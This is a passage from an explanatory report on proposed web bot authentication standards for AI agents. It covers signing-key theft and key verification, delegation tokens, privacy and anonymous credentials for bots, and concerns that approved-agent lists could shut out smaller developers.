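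If someone steals a signing key, the company's only remedy under the current draft is to replace the public key on its website. Other websites may keep using saved copies of the old key until those copies expire. The draft's sample file lets them keep a copy for a day, so a host that fetched the old key just before it was replaced could accept the thief's requests for almost 24 more hours.

Keeping the credentials separate limits what the thief can do in that time. A thief who has only the company's signing key can pose as the company's agent but can't produce the developer's delegation token. A host that accepts signed requests without requiring a delegation token loses this protection.

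Mistakes in checking keys can be as harmful as key theft. At a working-group meeting in November 2025, recorded by the IETF (2025), the body that develops many internet standards, an engineer pointed out that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address. The September 2026 draft requires websites to match each key with the address it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish their own key, wait for a website to save it, and then sign requests that named a well-known company. The signatures would pass the website's check, and the website would blame the company for the requests.

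Chan and colleagues worry that people will trust IDs too much and accuse an innocent user, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. They advise investigators not to rely on an ID alone. People can also lend their IDs, which would make the record misleading even if the system worked correctly.

### Privacy and competition

The delegation scheme could give OpenID providers a detailed view of people's lives. If the developer's agent uses her Google login at a host, a pharmacy and a dating site, Google may be able to see all three logins. South and colleagues suggest giving each site a different pseudonym for her, or using credentials that an agent can show without involving the provider every time, though either would add complexity.

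If an agent keeps the same ID for months, websites that compare records can learn its user's habits. Chan and colleagues expect advertisers to target such agents, and fear providers will rank users and unfairly refuse some.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, object to identifying every bot. With such identification, a government website could block a program that tracks police activity, a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop could block price comparisons. They propose anonymous credentials for bots instead. An organisation they call an anchor checks a bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company. The bot can then prove to a website that the anchor approved it, without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is.

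The website can still limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't keep a list of banned bots or see what a particular bot has done over time. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that one operator can collect many credentials if an anchor registers operators cheaply and carelessly.

This seems a fair exchange for a website with public pages, since most of the harm comes from too many requests. It suits the hosting company much less, because if the developer's server sends phishing emails, the host wants to find her. An anonymous credential would prevent that unless she had also identified herself another way, such as by paying with a card.

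Small developers may have trouble if websites come to expect signatures. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) reports a concern that every bot might eventually have to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to launch and favour large companies. But a small operator that rents its servers currently loses its reputation whenever its network address changes. A signature would let it keep that reputation, and publishing a key costs very little.

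The lists of approved agents may matter more for competition than the signatures. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents" for programs that work for individual users, as distinct from a company's own crawler. Cloudflare protects many websites, helped write the draft, and also rents browsers to agents. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) supports signing requests but criticizes Cloudflare's version for making the company both the judge of which agents are acceptable and their point of entry to websites. Anyone can publish a key, but many websites might still be closed to an agent that Cloudflare left off its list.

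The standard could still change. At the November 2025 meeting, several engineers wanted the IETF group to define the problem before working on a solution. The group has since adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft, which expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.
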